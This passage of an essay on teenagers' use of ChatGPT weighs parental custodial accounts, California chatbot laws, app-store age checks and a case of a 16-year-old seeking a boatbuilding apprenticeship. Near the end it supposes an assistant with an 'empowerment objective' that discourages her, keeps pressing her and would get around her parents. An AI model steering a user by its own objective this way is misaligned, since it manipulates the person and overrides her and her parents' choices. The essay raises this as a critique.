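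Under ChatGPT's current rules, a girl under 16 who asks about contraception has privacy similar to what *Gillick* allows her with a doctor, because her parents can't read her conversations and none of the three kinds of alert covers the subject. Under a custodial account, her parents could find out that she had asked, or stop ChatGPT from answering. Burtell and Thayer accept this and would leave the choice to each family. They write that some parents will be comfortable with questions about sex education and others will want the AI to be only a mathematics tutor.

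Burtell and Thayer's proposal doesn't reduce a parent's powers as the child gets older. Parents could choose to give up some of those powers, but otherwise a 17-year-old's account would work like a nine-year-old's. Requiring monitoring to decrease with age would answer much of the objection about development and still fully cover the youngest users, for whom Burtell and Thayer's argument is strongest.

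Arthur Evans Jr., chief executive of the American Psychological Association, said in OpenAI's December 2025 announcement that trusted adults should thoroughly supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them, partly so that they learn to think independently. Discussion may help more with this than supervision. When a parent asks her son why he believed a chatbot's answer, he gets practice in judging it. He doesn't get that practice if she only reads the transcript.

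The two sides also differ over how far to trust companies. Burtell and Thayer think firms profit from keeping children engaged, and they point to internal guidelines at Meta that treated romantic or sensual conversations with children as acceptable until journalists asked about them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI has committed to optimizing answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders have little way to check this commitment, which is a good argument for the quarterly reports even if one rejects the custodial accounts.

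### What the law requires

So far, American law has done more to regulate companies than to give parents powers. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) describes a package of California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in late 2025. They require AI companies to restrict what chatbots say to teenagers about certain topics, direct teenagers to support services, and remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Companies must also publish their safety protocols and report major incidents. None of the provisions Curry describes lets a parent see or control anything. Curry adds that a national law then in preparation might replace state rules with weaker ones.

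Burtell and Thayer wrote in July 2026 that no company has to tell parents about risks or give them controls over use. California's disclosure rules seem to meet part of the demand for information about risks, but they don't require the regular figures on harm to minors that Burtell and Thayer want.

Laws on app stores may eventually affect parents more. The App Store Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, would make app stores verify users' ages and pass the information to the apps they download. Several states have enacted their own versions. Burtell and Thayer want to build custodial accounts on this system, so that a child couldn't avoid being linked to a parent by signing up alone. With verified ages, ChatGPT would also no longer need to estimate whether a user is 13 from the times of day they are active.

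### A sixteen-year-old who wants to leave school

Suppose a 16-year-old girl wants to leave school for an apprenticeship with a boatbuilder. This is legal where she lives, but her parents are firmly against it. She asks ChatGPT to help her write the application.

Under OpenAI's written rules, ChatGPT should probably help her. A user's request stands unless it conflicts with a higher rule, and building boats under supervision isn't a listed danger. The commitment to encourage offline support suggests ChatGPT should also advise her to talk to her parents or another adult. Her parents' opposition doesn't count as an instruction. If they have linked their accounts to hers, they can block her from using ChatGPT during certain hours, but no setting forbids a particular kind of help, and she can always unlink. With a custodial account, they could type "don't help her leave school" into the text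 box.

An assistant with an unmodified empowerment objective would start by counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing school would make her certain to be able to enter any of 16 occupations, while the apprenticeship would lead to nine, eight of which are also among the 16. The ninth is boatbuilding. If she has an offer from the boatyard and hasn't yet accepted it, all 17 are open to her:

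$$\text{school: } \log_2 16 = 4 \qquad \text{undecided: } \log_2 17 = 4.09 \qquad \text{apprenticeship: } \log_2 9 = 3.17$$

Helping her get the offer therefore adds 0.09 bits for as long as she can keep it open. If she accepts, she loses 0.83 bits. If she has three months to decide and fifty years of working life, an assistant that adds up her bits over time without discounting would help her apply only if the chance that she would accept were below about 1 in 1,900.

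The calculation ignores her parents' opinion, although the result seems to put the assistant on their side. If the apprenticeship led to 20 occupations instead of nine, it would be worth 4.32 bits. The assistant would then have a reason to help her, to keep urging her if she began to have doubts, and to get around her parents if they stood in the way. Including the parents' power in the objective would protect them only a little, since the formula for combining people's power gives the most weight to whoever has the least.

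| What she asks for | OpenAI's written rules | Custodial account | Unmodified empowerment objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help applying, if the apprenticeship leads to 9 occupations | Helps, and suggests talking to her parents | Refuses if her parents have forbidden it | Discourages her |
| Help applying, if it leads to 20 | Helps, and suggests talking to her parents | Refuses if her parents have forbidden it | Helps, and urges her on if she hesitates |
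| Help forging her father's signature | Refuses | Refuses | Depends on how the forgery would affect her power |
| Help running away tonight to stay with a stranger | Urges her to turn to a trusted adult, but sends no alert | May alert her parents, depending on their settings | Tries to stop her if it predicts lasting harm |

The second column shows what the rules require, but the institute's tests give plenty of reason to expect lapses. The last row also shows a gap in the rules. Running away to a stranger is more urgent than many of the conversations OpenAI's reviewers look at, but it fits none of the three kinds of alert unless she also mentions harming herself.

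ChatGPT's rules aren't based on which choice would leave the girl with more control over her life. A wise teacher might consider that, and might talk her out of a mistake. But if she still wants to build boats at 18, ChatGPT's teenage rules and her parents' settings will no longer apply to her. An assistant with the empowerment objective would keep discouraging her, because turning 18 doesn't change the number of occupations it counts.
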